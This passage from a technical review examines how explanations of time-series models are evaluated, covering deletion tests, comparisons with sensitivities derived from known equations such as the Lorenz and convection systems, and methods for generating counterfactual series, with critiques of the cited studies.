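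In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained networks on series that each hid a single pattern (a plateau, pulse, wave or ramp) in 150 steps of noise. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. In one dataset, the plateau lasted 30 steps for one class and 60 for the other, and both networks classified every test series correctly. Yet for the long plateaus, integrated gradients scored −0.10 with both networks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

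Baer and colleagues suggest that the attributions focus on the points where the level changes. Two edges are enough to measure a plateau's length, but the answer key marks all 60 steps as relevant. The key is questionable for the short plateaus too. A short plateau differs from a long one in that the neighbouring steps are not raised, but the key counts those steps as irrelevant.

Simple tasks reduce this problem but do not remove it. Tonekaboni and colleagues also built a dataset in which the label switches to 1 at the first spike in one variable and stays there. They kept the task easy so that the network would learn the right relation, and it predicted the labels almost perfectly. The answer key includes only the first spike, while gradient methods also highlighted later ones. But a network could also get every label right by checking whether any spike has occurred so far. After two spikes,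 either one would be enough for that network's prediction, so highlighting both would describe it fairly.

### Deleting the inputs that rank highest

Real data come without a known correct explanation, so researchers delete the inputs an explanation ranks highest and observe how the model's output changes. Baer and colleagues call this the de facto standard when the true answer is unknown. Among the studies of time-series classifiers that replace the deleted inputs with zeros or random noise, they cite Turbé and colleagues' 2023 evaluation in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) measures how far the classifier's score drops as more of the inputs are corrupted. It also examines how the drops vary between series, since the average can be good even when there are many failures.

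Some deletion tests measure the loss of accuracy, which requires the true labels. Jang and colleagues object that this shifts the focus from the model to the data. If a model relies on a misleading input, deleting that input may improve its accuracy, and an explanation method that correctly identified the input would then get a lower score. Measuring the change in the model's prediction avoids this problem.

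#### Effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues also object to deleting many inputs at once. Suppose a model adds up the effects of a patient's readings. Blood pressure raises the risk score by 3, oxygen level lowers it by 3, and two minor readings raise it by 1 each. A good method ranks blood pressure and oxygen first. Deleting both together changes the risk score by −3 + 3 = 0, so by this test they don't matter. A poor method that ranks the two minor readings first does better on the test, because deleting them changes the risk score by 2.

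Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), deletes inputs one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes:

CPD = Σₖ ‖ F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁) ‖₁

Here xₖ is the series after k deletions, F gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. For the risk score in the example, the same calculation gives 3 + 3 = 6 for the good method and 1 + 1 = 2 for the poor one. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, deletes the lowest-ranked inputs first, so a small total is better.

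They tested this on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. When they ranked readings by the size of their integrated gradients and deleted the top 10 per cent together, 97.4 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. When they ranked by signed value instead, so that the deleted readings pushed in the same direction, only 85.5 per cent did. That was a better result than Extrmask's 93.0 per cent, and better than those of two other recent methods. On CPD over 50 deletions, however, ranking by size did better than ranking by sign (0.342 against 0.248). The old test therefore rewards methods for grouping inputs that push the same way. On the companion measure, deleting the inputs that mask-learning methods such as Extrmask and ContraLSP had supposedly found unimportant changed the predictions considerably, because these methods tend to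 give zero importance to inputs that count against the prediction.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method can inflate its CPD score by alternating between positive and negative inputs. Suppose four inputs contribute +3, +3, −3 and −3 to the log-odds, so the predicted probability is 50 per cent. Deleting both positive inputs first moves the probability to 5 per cent, then to 0.2, then back to 5 and 50, for a score of about 1.0. Deleting the same four inputs in alternating order moves it from 50 to 5 per cent and back twice, for a score of 1.8.

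TIMING is a variant of integrated gradients. The usual path from a baseline of zero scales up the whole series together, which preserves the relationships between its values and can produce off-manifold series. TIMING leaves randomly chosen segments at their recorded values, scales only the rest, and averages the results. Its attributions no longer add up to the change in the output. On the MIMIC-III model, TIMING raised CPD from 0.342 to 0.366, so most of the high score comes from ordinary integrated gradients. The gain was much larger on a dataset of simulated boiler faults, where CPD rose from 0.75 to 1.58 when zeros replaced the deleted values.

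### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Deletion tests, like attribution methods, must replace the deleted readings with something. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on recordings of brain activity, the choice of replacement affected the scores more than the choice of method. They replaced the 10 per cent of inputs that each method ranked highest and measured how well the classifier still performed, with lower scores indicating a better attribution. When the replacements were averages, Dynamask, TimeX and TimeX++ scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and Dynamask did best. When they were zeros, the three methods scored between 0.36 and 0.45, and TimeX++ did marginally better than the others. Replacing random inputs gave 0.94 in both cases.

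Methods tend to do best when the test replaces inputs in the same way as the method does. Menadjiev and colleagues tested each method with two kinds of replacement, one produced by the generator from their own method, GRAIL, and the other a fixed replacement that ignores realism. They measured the rank correlation between the importance a method assigns and the model's response to a deletion. On synthetic data, GRAIL scored 0.87 with generated replacements and −0.18 with fixed ones, while integrated gradients scored −0.29 with generated replacements and 0.57 with fixed ones. Which of the two methods appears to work therefore depends on the replacement used in the test.

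Menadjiev and colleagues write that GRAIL still wins on real data with fixed replacements, but their results don't support this as a general claim. With fixed replacements, GRAIL did not lead on any of their six datasets. On heartbeats it scored 0.37, close to the 0.40 and 0.34 of the two methods most similar to it, while a version of WindowSHAP reached 0.52. With generated replacements, GRAIL or its automatic version led on all six datasets. Realistic replacements are a sensible choice, but this test used GRAIL's own generator, so it cannot show how GRAIL would perform with realistic replacements from another source.

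The same kind of match may help explain a reversal in the results for FIT. In 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues deleted the 50 most important readings per patient from a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III. They replaced each one with the previous reading, because neighbouring values are so similar that removing a single measurement would not remove its information. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell by 0.133 with FIT and by 0.056 with integrated gradients. In 2025, Jang and colleagues also deleted 50 readings from a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III, but replaced them with zeros. The CPD was 0.015 for FIT and 0.342 for integrated gradients.

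Replacing a reading with the previous one removes what is new in it, which is the part FIT measures. Replacing the reading with zero removes its whole value, which is what integrated gradients measures from a zero baseline. The choice of replacement may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ, because the 2020 test used only patients whose risk had changed sharply, and the studies used different scores.

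*TempShap* is more careful in one respect, because it ranks inputs on 24 stretches of data and tests the ranking on the next 24. It finds that Shapley rankings do better than scores from changing one input at a time, particularly when inputs are redundant, because changing only one of two equivalent inputs may have little effect. However, the test replaces deleted values with training averages, as the TempShap method itself does. Menadjiev and colleagues' results show that a test can favour methods built around the replacement it uses, so using the same replacement for every method is not enough to make the test a comparison of rankings alone, as the paper argues it is.

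### Where the two tests disagree

Researchers can run both tests on the same model if the data are synthetic, as Ismail and colleagues did in 2020. They had generated the noise themselves, so they could replace deleted inputs with fresh draws from the same process and avoid unrealistic values. Even so, the methods whose top inputs caused the steepest loss of accuracy when replaced mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

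Baer and colleagues examined the disagreement class by class. For the deletion test, they replaced time steps with zeros or noise, starting once with the most important and once with the least important, and averaged the difference in the predicted probability. Attributions matched the planted pattern better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but they scored better on the deletion test for the other class in six of eight. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two tests' scores for individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

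It makes sense that a taller pattern is easier to locate. The deletion result is harder to explain, but it may reflect how classifiers treat altered series. Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that most classifiers confidently assign a series of zeros to one particular class. If a network assigns heavily altered series to class 1, deletion will reduce its confidence for class 0 but not for class 1, however accurate the attributions are. An average over both classes hides this difference, because a method that scores 0.6 for one class and 0 for the other gets the same average as one that scores 0.3 for both.

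Baer and colleagues tested only three general-purpose methods on series with one variable. Jang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tested methods made for time series on Switch-Feature, which has three variables. Extrmask and ContraLSP matched the planted answer best overall, but their CPD scores (0.174 and 0.158) were lower than those of integrated gradients (0.196) and TIMING (0.208). Jang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the mask-learning methods recover the designer's rule but describe the model less well.

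That would be true if the network also relies on variables that the answer key marks as irrelevant, as the best possible model for the State data must. But CPD alone cannot establish this, because replacing values with a fixed one may change the network's output in ways that never occur on normal data. For synthetic data, researchers could settle this by redrawing only the variables marked as irrelevant, using the process that generated them, and checking whether the predictions change. If the predictions change, the answer key is wrong for that network, and a method that matches the key perfectly has missed some of the variables the network uses.

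## Tests against systems whose equations are known

If training data come from a simulator with known equations, researchers can differentiate those equations to get the simulated system's true sensitivities. They train a network on simulated trajectories, compute an explanation from it, and compare that explanation with the same quantity computed from the equations. This test doesn't require labels for which inputs matter, or deleting any inputs.

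This comparison tests the network and the explanation method together. In the leaky tank, an extra litre at the start leaves 0.729 litres at hour 3. A surrogate that has learned a retained fraction of 0.91 instead of 0.9 gives 0.754. The explanation describes the surrogate correctly, so the 3 per cent error comes entirely from what the surrogate learned.

Errors in the derivative can be much larger, even when forecasts are accurate. Suppose a surrogate predicts the tank's next level as 0.9x + 0.001 sin(1000x). Its forecast is never wrong by more than a thousandth of a litre, but its derivative, 0.9 + cos(1000x), swings between −0.1 and 1.9. Training on forecast error controls the derivative only indirectly, through the values at neighbouring states.

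### Seven explanations of the Lorenz system

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares a neural network's derivatives with those of the Lorenz system with its usual parameters. The network has three hidden layers and uses the current x, y and z to predict their values 0.25 time units later, a little under a quarter of the Lyapunov time. Its R² on unseen data was 0.9999. The network makes this forecast in one step, whereas the numerical solver takes 25, so the network's derivatives should equal the product of the solver's 25 one-step Jacobians.

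They applied seven methods: saliency, integrated gradients, exact Shapley values, input × gradient, and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the input's value. LRP passes the prediction backward through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs.

- The ε rule assigns almost exactly 3 and −1. It includes a small correction that keeps the division stable when contributions nearly cancel.
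- The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1, it assigns 2.4 and −0.4.
- The α1β0 rule ignores negative contributions and assigns 2 and 0.

The seven methods' formulas measure different things, so no single reference suits them all. Higgs and colleagues built three references, each by taking an existing method's formula and replacing the network's derivative with the one from the Lorenz equations.

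| Family | Methods | Reference from the equations | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Saliency | The derivative | How much would a small change in this input change the forecast? |
| Implicit baseline | Input × gradient, LRP | The derivative times the input's value | How much does this input contribute, compared with a reference that the method fixes? |
| Explicit baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | The average derivative on the way from a chosen baseline, times the distance from it | How much does this input contribute, compared with that baseline? |

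Higgs and colleagues compared the methods with the references at 500 states. Except for the α1β0 rule, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the same family. Correlations with a reference for a different family were only 0.19 to 0.33. Signs agreed in 90 to 100 per cent of cases within a family and 65 to 76 per cent across families. They attribute the fairly high sign agreement across families to the Lorenz equations, which they say fix the signs. That can't be the whole reason, because multiplying by x reverses the sign whenever x is negative.

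The low correlations across families can occur without any fault in the network. In the tank, even a perfect surrogate would give a sensitivity of x(3) to x(0) of 0.729 at every level, while input × gradient would give 0.729 x(0), which rises with the level. A Shapley map that differs from an adjoint map is therefore weak evidence against either the network or the method. The high correlations within families show mainly that this network had learned fairly accurate derivatives overall.

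The α1β0 rule also differed from the two related rules: its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with input × gradient, compared with 0.95 for theirs. The rule ignores negative contributions, which can make sense for a classifier, where users often want to know which evidence supports a class. But a temperature forecast depends on both heating and cooling, and Higgs and colleagues advise against using the rule for such quantities.

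The choice of baseline mattered too. Integrated gradients normally used the average state. When Higgs and colleagues used a state at the far left of the left lobe, the scores fell to almost zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. When they filled in missing values for the Shapley calculation from real states close to the one being explained, the map resembled the saliency map. So the comparison a method makes seems to matter more than its algorithm.

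### One reference for every method: a steel furnace

Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, used the same design for an electric arc furnace used to make steel. They converted an existing chemical simulation so that software could differentiate it automatically. The inputs included the arc's power and the rates at which the operator adds oxygen and carbon, and the output was the carbon content of the finished steel. They trained several models on about 10,000 simulated batches, adding increasing amounts of noise to the training inputs.

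One study compared every explanation with the simulation's true sensitivities, including those from SHAP and LIME, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Gradient-type methods worked well, especially when averaged over similar cases. SHAP and LIME did poorly even without noise. Random data gave a score of about 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

The scoring explains at least part of this result. It multiplies each explanation by the input values, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1, and compares them with the true sensitivities after the same treatment. For example, the model x₁ + x₂ has true derivatives of 1 and 1. If both inputs average zero, a case with values 1 and −3 has Shapley values of 1 and −3. Multiplying by the inputs turns the derivatives into 1 and −3, and the Shapley values into 1 and 9. After rescaling, the derivatives become 1 and 0, and the Shapley values become 0 and 1.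 The Shapley values therefore get the lowest possible score, even though they are correct. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours gradient-type methods.

Comparisons among the gradient-type methods are more informative. Their scores generally fell as noise made the models less accurate, so a model that predicts badly is likely to have wrong sensitivities too. The exception was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and whose explanations improved with a little noise. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, and Kantz and colleagues instead estimated sensitivities from small finite changes in the input. They suggest that noise smoothed the model's response.

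### Better agreement where forecasts are worse

Higgs and colleagues found that their Lorenz network's explanations agreed least with the equations in the regions where it forecast best.

They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which compares the patterns in two sets of numbers regardless of their overall size. It is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. To measure how unevenly the true Jacobian stretches small changes in different directions, they also divided the largest stretch by the smallest. This ratio is high in the corridor between the two lobes of the attractor, where a slight change in x or y can send the trajectory to the other lobe.

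For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the reference for the same family fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations from −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast error tended to rise with the ratio, but the correlation was only 0.23.

Higgs and colleagues explain the pattern by what the network needs to learn in each region. In the corridor, small differences grow quickly, so even a network that has learned the dynamics well makes larger errors. But a network could hardly forecast there without learning which small differences matter. On the lobes, differences stay small, and a network can forecast well with many wrong derivatives.

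The measure of agreement, cosine similarity, may also contribute, because the same absolute error lowers it more when the true derivatives are small. Suppose the network's derivative is exact for one input and too high by 0.5 for another. The cosine similarity is 0.999 if the true derivatives are 10 and 0, but 0.71 if they are 0.5 and 0. The network's absolute errors may therefore be no larger on the lobes than elsewhere. Rankings of the inputs still need more care there, because small errors can change which input appears to matter most.

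An earlier study, *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, 2024), found a similar gap in networks trained to predict the Lorenz system's next state after a short step. The networks had small test errors and reproduced the largest Lyapunov exponent, about 0.9, reasonably well, but they got the most negative one, about −14.5, wrong. That exponent describes how fast changes that point away from the attractor die out, which happens so quickly that trajectories on the attractor contain hardly any examples of them. The lack of examples may not be the only reason for the error, though, since adding states from off the attractor did not give the networks the right long-run statistics. Training on the true Jacobians as well as the states reduced the overall error in the exponents from 9.7 to 0.01 for the simplest type of network.

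### Four models of a heated fluid

The Lorenz system is a drastically simplified model of Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a kind of fluid motion. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version, a two-dimensional simulation with temperature and velocity on a grid of 128 by 64 points. Its state has about 25,000 numbers, compared with three in the Lorenz system.

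Four kinds of network were trained on the same 50 trajectories with the same loss and optimiser. FNO and AFNO represent the fields as sums of waves. Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention, which lets distant parts of the fluid influence one another. On 20 new trajectories, the average relative forecast error stayed below about 0.12 for all four networks over a 100-step rollout.

Chen and colleagues tested how sensitive the average temperature in a small target region at step 20 is to the earlier temperature and velocity fields. They backpropagated through each network's rollout and compared the result with the adjoint of the simulation. The network and the adjoint describe the same simulation, whereas earlier comparisons of this kind often used a physical model with different variables or resolution, so a mismatch might have come from those differences.

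| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity to the adjoint | Mean relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

The relative error is the size of the difference between the two maps divided by the size of the adjoint map. A map with zero sensitivity everywhere would have a relative error of 1, and three of the four networks had average errors above that.

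According to the adjoint, the temperature in the target region of one test trajectory depended on an elongated band some distance away, along the edge of a convection current that later moved into the region. IFactFormer-RB reproduced this band. Swin Transformer broke it into patches of opposite sign and exaggerated the sensitivities near the target. It also showed little sensitivity along much of the fluid's path, so an analyst relying on its map would look for the cause in the wrong place.

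A more physical measure of forecast quality showed part of the problem. Swin Transformer's error in the Nusselt number, which measures how much heat the moving fluid carries, eventually exceeded AFNO's, even though Swin's fields were more accurate. But the networks differed much less on this measure than on the sensitivities.

#### Are the gradients merely noisy?

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so small wiggles in the networks' outputs, like those in the sine example, could have caused the poor maps. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the initial state by finite amounts and running both the simulation and the networks from the altered states.

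Each network's gradient closely predicted how that network's forecast changed, so the gradients described the networks correctly. The adjoint also predicted the simulation's response well, except for the largest changes. The networks and the simulation therefore actually respond differently to the same disturbance. IFactFormer-RB came closest to the simulation's response, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer.

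A network's sensitivities matter even to people with no interest in explanations, because forecasters estimate uncertainty by starting a model from many slightly different states and observing how far the forecasts spread. If the sensitivities are wrong, the spread will be wrong too, even if each single forecast is good.

Four networks are too few to establish how closely forecast accuracy and the quality of sensitivities are related in general, and the best forecaster here also had the best sensitivities. Chen and colleagues offer only hypotheses about why some designs did better, because the networks differ in more than one way. One hypothesis is that FNO and AFNO may lose localised effects when they drop terms from their sums of waves.

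### Why rollouts can hide wrong sensitivities

It may seem odd that a network with such poor sensitivities can produce a good rollout, since each step passes on the errors of the last. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, provide the mathematics for an answer. Let e(n) be the error after n steps, d(n) the new mistake that the network makes at each step, and J(n) the network's Jacobian. While errors are small,

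e(n+1) ≈ J(n) e(n) + d(n)

The Jacobian affects the rollout only through its product with e(n), so it can be wrong in every other direction without affecting the forecast. A sensitivity map depends on all directions, which may explain why Swin Transformer produced good forecasts but a poor map.

Bangera and Gupta also calculated what the error would be if a network made the same mistakes but passed them on through the true Jacobian. The *amplification ratio* is the actual error divided by this figure. Suppose the leaky tank stays at 10 litres with a steady inflow of 1 litre an hour, and a surrogate predicts the next level as 0.99x + 0.11. Its first forecast is 10.01, an error of 0.01 litres, but in a rollout it settles at 11, an error of 1 litre. With the same hourly mistake and the true derivative of 0.9, it would settle at 10.1, an error of 0.1 litres, so the amplification ratio is 10.

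They tested 21 combinations of equation, architecture and network size on four chaotic equations, measuring the errors after one Lyapunov time. Some networks had ratios near 1, so their errors grew only about as fast as errors grow in the true system. For one smaller design, trained on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the median ratio was 33. Further training to match the true Jacobian reduced the rollout error by more than 10 per cent in all 20 runs with a ratio of at least 4, but in only one of the 34 runs with a ratio of 1.25 or less. They chose these thresholds after seeing the results, though nearby thresholds gave a similar split. Adding noise to the training inputs worked about as well for the smaller networks. This fits the suggestion that a little noise improved the furnace explanations by smoothing the model.

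In a long rollout, a network's sensitivities can also be wrong because it has reached the wrong states. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) examined this on Lorenz-96, a larger chaotic system, by calculating Lyapunov exponents from the same learned Jacobians along the network's own trajectory and along the true one. Using the true trajectory reduced the error by 89 to 99.7 per cent.

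When Jacobians are available, training on them is a direct remedy. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) adds this to the usual training on states, and saves computation by checking only some of the Jacobian's entries at each update. *Watch your neighbors* (Ko, Giraldo and Lee, 2026) does without known equations by training a network to reproduce how groups of neighbouring states spread out or contract in the data.

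### From small systems to large ones

Higgs and colleagues call the Lorenz system "a best case". Its equations are exact, and three variables are few enough to plot every state. Weather centres have adjoints for many of their physical models, though many other fields have none. But these physical models approximate the atmosphere, so a mismatch could come from an error in either the physical model or the model being explained.

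The studies also differ greatly in how much data they use relative to the size of the state. Higgs and colleagues trained on about 128,000 states of a system with three variables, while Chen and colleagues' 50 trajectories contain about 17,500 states of a system with 25,000 variables. This may partly explain the weaker agreement in the convection study, although the studies also differ in their networks and in how they score agreement.

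Small systems can also give much better results. Wang, Chen and Thuerey (2026), in *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity*, trained small networks on a three-variable model of flow past a cylinder. At an ordinary point on a trajectory, the networks gave the largest sensitivity between two different variables as −0.372, when the true value was −0.376. They averaged the Jacobians of five networks, which reduces random errors. Their 100 training trajectories also started from random points before settling into a regular cycle, so the data covered the system's response to many kinds of disturbance. On a larger nonlinear system, their networks identified the disturbance that grows fastest but not the finer details of the Jacobian.

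Good results on a small system are evidence about that network and its training data, but they don't establish that the same method will produce physically correct maps for a weather model. A bad result is more informative in one respect, because it shows that accurate forecasts do not guarantee correct sensitivities, even when data are plentiful and the equations are simple.

### When an explanation should change sharply

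Researchers often judge explanation methods by their *robustness*, meaning that a small change in the input should change the explanation only slightly. Higgs and colleagues object that this can be the wrong standard for dynamical systems. Near a tipping point, small changes have large effects, so a correct explanation may have to change abruptly too.

The rule x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), whose outcome depends on the sign of the starting value, is a simple example. The derivative of x(10) with respect to x(0) is 1,024 at x(0) = 0 and about 0.28 at x(0) = 0.01. These starting points are almost identical, but the correct sensitivities differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so an explanation method that reported them correctly would score very poorly on robustness.

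The derivative averaged over all starting points between −0.5 and 0.5 is about 1.9. This average changes much less from one starting point to the next, so it would score better. It is also the right answer for someone interested in changes of about that size, but it does not reveal the switch at 0.

An abrupt change can still be a mistake, as in the sine example, where the surrogate's derivative varies widely while the tank's is always 0.9. When the equations are known, researchers can check whether the true sensitivity changes as much between the same two states. When they are unknown, researchers can rerun the model from both states with small finite changes, as Chen and colleagues did. Rerunning the model shows whether the explanation describes it correctly, but not whether the real system has a tipping point there.

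## Generating and testing counterfactual time series

A counterfactual search starts from a preferred output and looks for an input that produces it, whereas sensitivity analysis starts from a change in the input. Most search algorithms edit an existing series rather than rerun the process that generated it, because classifiers do not simulate the process they label.

### The optimisation problem

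Let x be a recorded series of T values that a classifier puts in one class, and x′ an edited version that should land in another. Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, choose the x′ that minimises

(1/T) Σ (x′ₜ − xₜ)² + (1/T) Σ |x′ₜ − xₜ| + λ [ max(0, τ − p(x′)) + R(x′) ]

The first term keeps the edited series close to the recorded one, and the second discourages changing many values. In the brackets, p(x′) is the classifier's probability for the target class, and the term containing it is zero once that probability reaches the threshold τ. R(x′) measures how much the edited series differs from real series of the target class, and λ sets the weight of the two bracketed terms. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, add that an algorithm should be able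 to offer several edits, because readers may differ in which ones they find helpful.

These aims can conflict even in simple cases. Suppose a monitor signals a fever when ten hourly temperatures average more than 38 °C, and all ten of a patient's readings are 38.5 °C. To stop the signal, the smallest edit by squared distance lowers every reading by half a degree, while the edit that changes the fewest readings lowers one of them to 33.5 °C. No patient cools by five degrees and warms up again within two hours, so a realism term would exclude the second edit.

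### Four ways to search

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) sorts the existing algorithms into six families: gradient-type optimisation, borrowing from similar cases, evolutionary search, search in a learned latent space, editing characteristic segments, and combining several approaches.

Gradient search starts with a copy of the recorded series. It computes the derivative of the objective with respect to each value, moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The method requires a differentiable classifier. Without a realism term in the objective, the search can end with tiny changes that flip the predicted class for no visible reason.

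Delaney and colleagues' method, Native Guide, borrows values from a real series.

1. Find the most similar recorded series that belongs to the other class.
2. Use an attribution map to find the stretch that matters most to the classifier.
3. Copy a short piece of that stretch into the series being explained.
4. Lengthen the piece until the class changes. In the worst case, this copies the whole neighbour.

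They write that starting from a recorded series guarantees plausibility, but this is true only of the neighbour, not of the spliced result. If one patient's heart rate is about 70 and the neighbour's is about 90, the spliced series jumps suddenly by about 20 beats per minute at each end of the splice. The method also depends on the attribution map, which may highlight the wrong stretch.

Evolutionary search needs only the classifier's outputs. It starts with a population of candidates, scores each one on the aims above and keeps the best. It then creates new candidates by combining two survivors position by position (crossover) and changing a few positions at random (mutation). In *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints*, Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2025) keep the better half of each generation, for up to 100 generations. The classifier has to evaluate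 every candidate in every generation, and two runs can give different answers.

All three approaches start from scratch for each new case. In *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) instead train a generator once.

1. An autoencoder learns to compress a series into a short code and to rebuild the series from it.
2. A second network, the actor, takes the code, the current class and the target class, and outputs a new code.
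3. The autoencoder turns the new code into a series, which the classifier labels. The reward is 1 if the label is the target class and 0 otherwise.
4. A third network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. Unlike the reward itself, this prediction has a useful gradient, which the training procedure uses to improve the actor. A distance penalty keeps the edits small.

After training, the method generates each counterfactual in a single pass. On 13 standard datasets, the edited series reliably reached the target class and did well on three outlier tests, but the total changes were larger than with methods that edit one stretch. Part of the difference may come from the autoencoder, which reconstructs the whole series imperfectly even when the code is unchanged. Comparing the edited series with the reconstructed original, rather than with the original itself, would separate these reconstruction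 errors from the changes that affect the class.

### Closeness against realism

Kostrzewa and colleagues compute the realism term R as the average distance from the edited series to the ten target-class series nearest the recorded one. They measure distance with dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses two series in time to find the alignment with the smallest total difference between matched points. If two otherwise flat series each have one spike of height 1, one step apart, the squared distance between them is 2 but the DTW distance is zero. The best alignment can switch abruptly as the values change, which complicates gradient search. Soft-DTW therefore replaces the minimum of the alignments' total differences a₁, …, aₘ with the smooth expression −γ log Σ exp(−aᵢ/γ), which approaches the minimum as γ shrinks.

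They compared their method with Glacier, which also searches by gradient, and M-CELS, which learns which values to replace with those of a similar series from another class. The table shows two of their eight datasets. CBF consists of artificial curves in three shapes (cylinder, bell and funnel), and Coffee contains 56 light spectra of two kinds of bean.

| Dataset | Method | Class changed | Total change | DTW distance to target class | Passed outlier test |
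|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | Soft-DTW | 100% | 9.87 | 0.19 | 100% |
| CBF | Glacier | 36% | 4.06 | 1.42 | 99% |
| CBF | M-CELS | 23% | 1.50 | 2.40 | 98% |
| Coffee | Soft-DTW | 100% | 5.98 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Coffee | Glacier | 46% | 9.18 | 1.02 | 100% |
| Coffee | M-CELS | 100% | 0.53 | 0.42 | 64% |

On CBF, the soft-DTW method changed the class every time but altered the series much more than the other methods did. Kostrzewa and colleagues count any change of class as a success, and CBF has three classes, so the new class may not be the intended one. Their averages also include failed attempts, which are naturally small because the edit stops before the class changes. These attempts lower the other methods' averages, so the CBF figures overstate how much more the soft-DTW method has to alter a series.

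The Coffee dataset allows a clearer comparison, because M-CELS and soft-DTW both changed the class every time. M-CELS made edits about a tenth the size of soft-DTW's, but more than a third of them failed the outlier test. On TwoLeadECG, a set of heartbeats, M-CELS changed the class in 97 per cent of cases with edits about a sixth the size of soft-DTW's. The outlier test passed 88 per cent of M-CELS's edits and all of soft-DTW's. These results suggest that closeness and realism conflict.

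The DTW column favours the soft-DTW method because its search minimises a smooth version of the distance that the test measures, with the same number of neighbours. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a good score expected. They also write that their method had the best DTW distance on every dataset. On Earthquakes, however, M-CELS had a lower distance (0.29 against 0.78), though it changed the class in only 17 per cent of cases.

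The outlier test, Isolation Forest, is independent of the search, but the methods score almost the same on it for the CBF dataset. A method can also score well without producing valid counterfactuals, because a real series that it has barely changed will usually pass. On the GunPoint dataset, Glacier did not change the predicted class of any series and still scored 100 per cent.

Whether a small edit or a realistic one is better depends on the reader's purpose. The recorded and edited series lie on opposite sides of the classifier's *decision boundary*, which separates inputs it labels differently. If the two series are nearly identical, they locate the boundary precisely. Kostrzewa and colleagues criticise their rivals' CBF edits for resembling adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a network. But if such an edit changes the class, a developer learns that the classifier relies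 on something an expert would ignore. An edit deep inside the target class shows what that class looks like, but not where the boundary is. An analyst could find a boundary point by gradually blending the recording into the edit and noting where the label changes.

### Forecasts and lifetimes

A counterfactual for a forecast targets a range or path of future values, since a forecast has no class to change. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) describes an earlier method, ForecastCF, which edits the past of a single series until the forecast stays between an upper and a lower limit. These edits can show how the forecast depends on past values, but a user cannot act on them, because past values such as a shop's sales last month are fixed.

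Kinjo's method, CET-X, changes only outside drivers, such as advertising, over the last few steps. It keeps the earlier history as recorded and rolls the model forward from there, so each change carries through to later predictions. The search minimises the squared distance between the predicted and desired paths plus a penalty for changing the drivers. Users can exclude drivers that nobody controls, such as the weather. The method changes only past values of the drivers, because Kinjo mainly wants to investigate past causes.

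In one test, Kinjo generated data from a known rule:

x(t) = 0.6 x(t−1) + 0.2 z₁(t−1) + 0.5 z₂(t−1) + noise

On average, the method raised the latest value of z₁ by 0.72 and that of z₂ by 1.72. One step earlier, the increases were 0.42 and 1.00. The changes to z₂ are about 2.4 times those to z₁, and the changes one step earlier are about 0.58 times the latest ones. The corresponding ratios in the true gradient are 2.5 and 0.6. For a linear model like this one, the counterfactual therefore mostly reproduces the gradient, scaled to reach the target.

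Kinjo also applied CET-X to 61 months of Japanese web searches for sake, Japanese cuisine and hot pot, and took the result as evidence that offering more Japanese cuisine would eventually raise sake sales. The data measure searches, not sales. Searches for sake and hot pot also follow a similar seasonal pattern, so cold weather may drive both. The counterfactual shows how to raise the model's forecast, but making the same change in practice may not increase sake sales.

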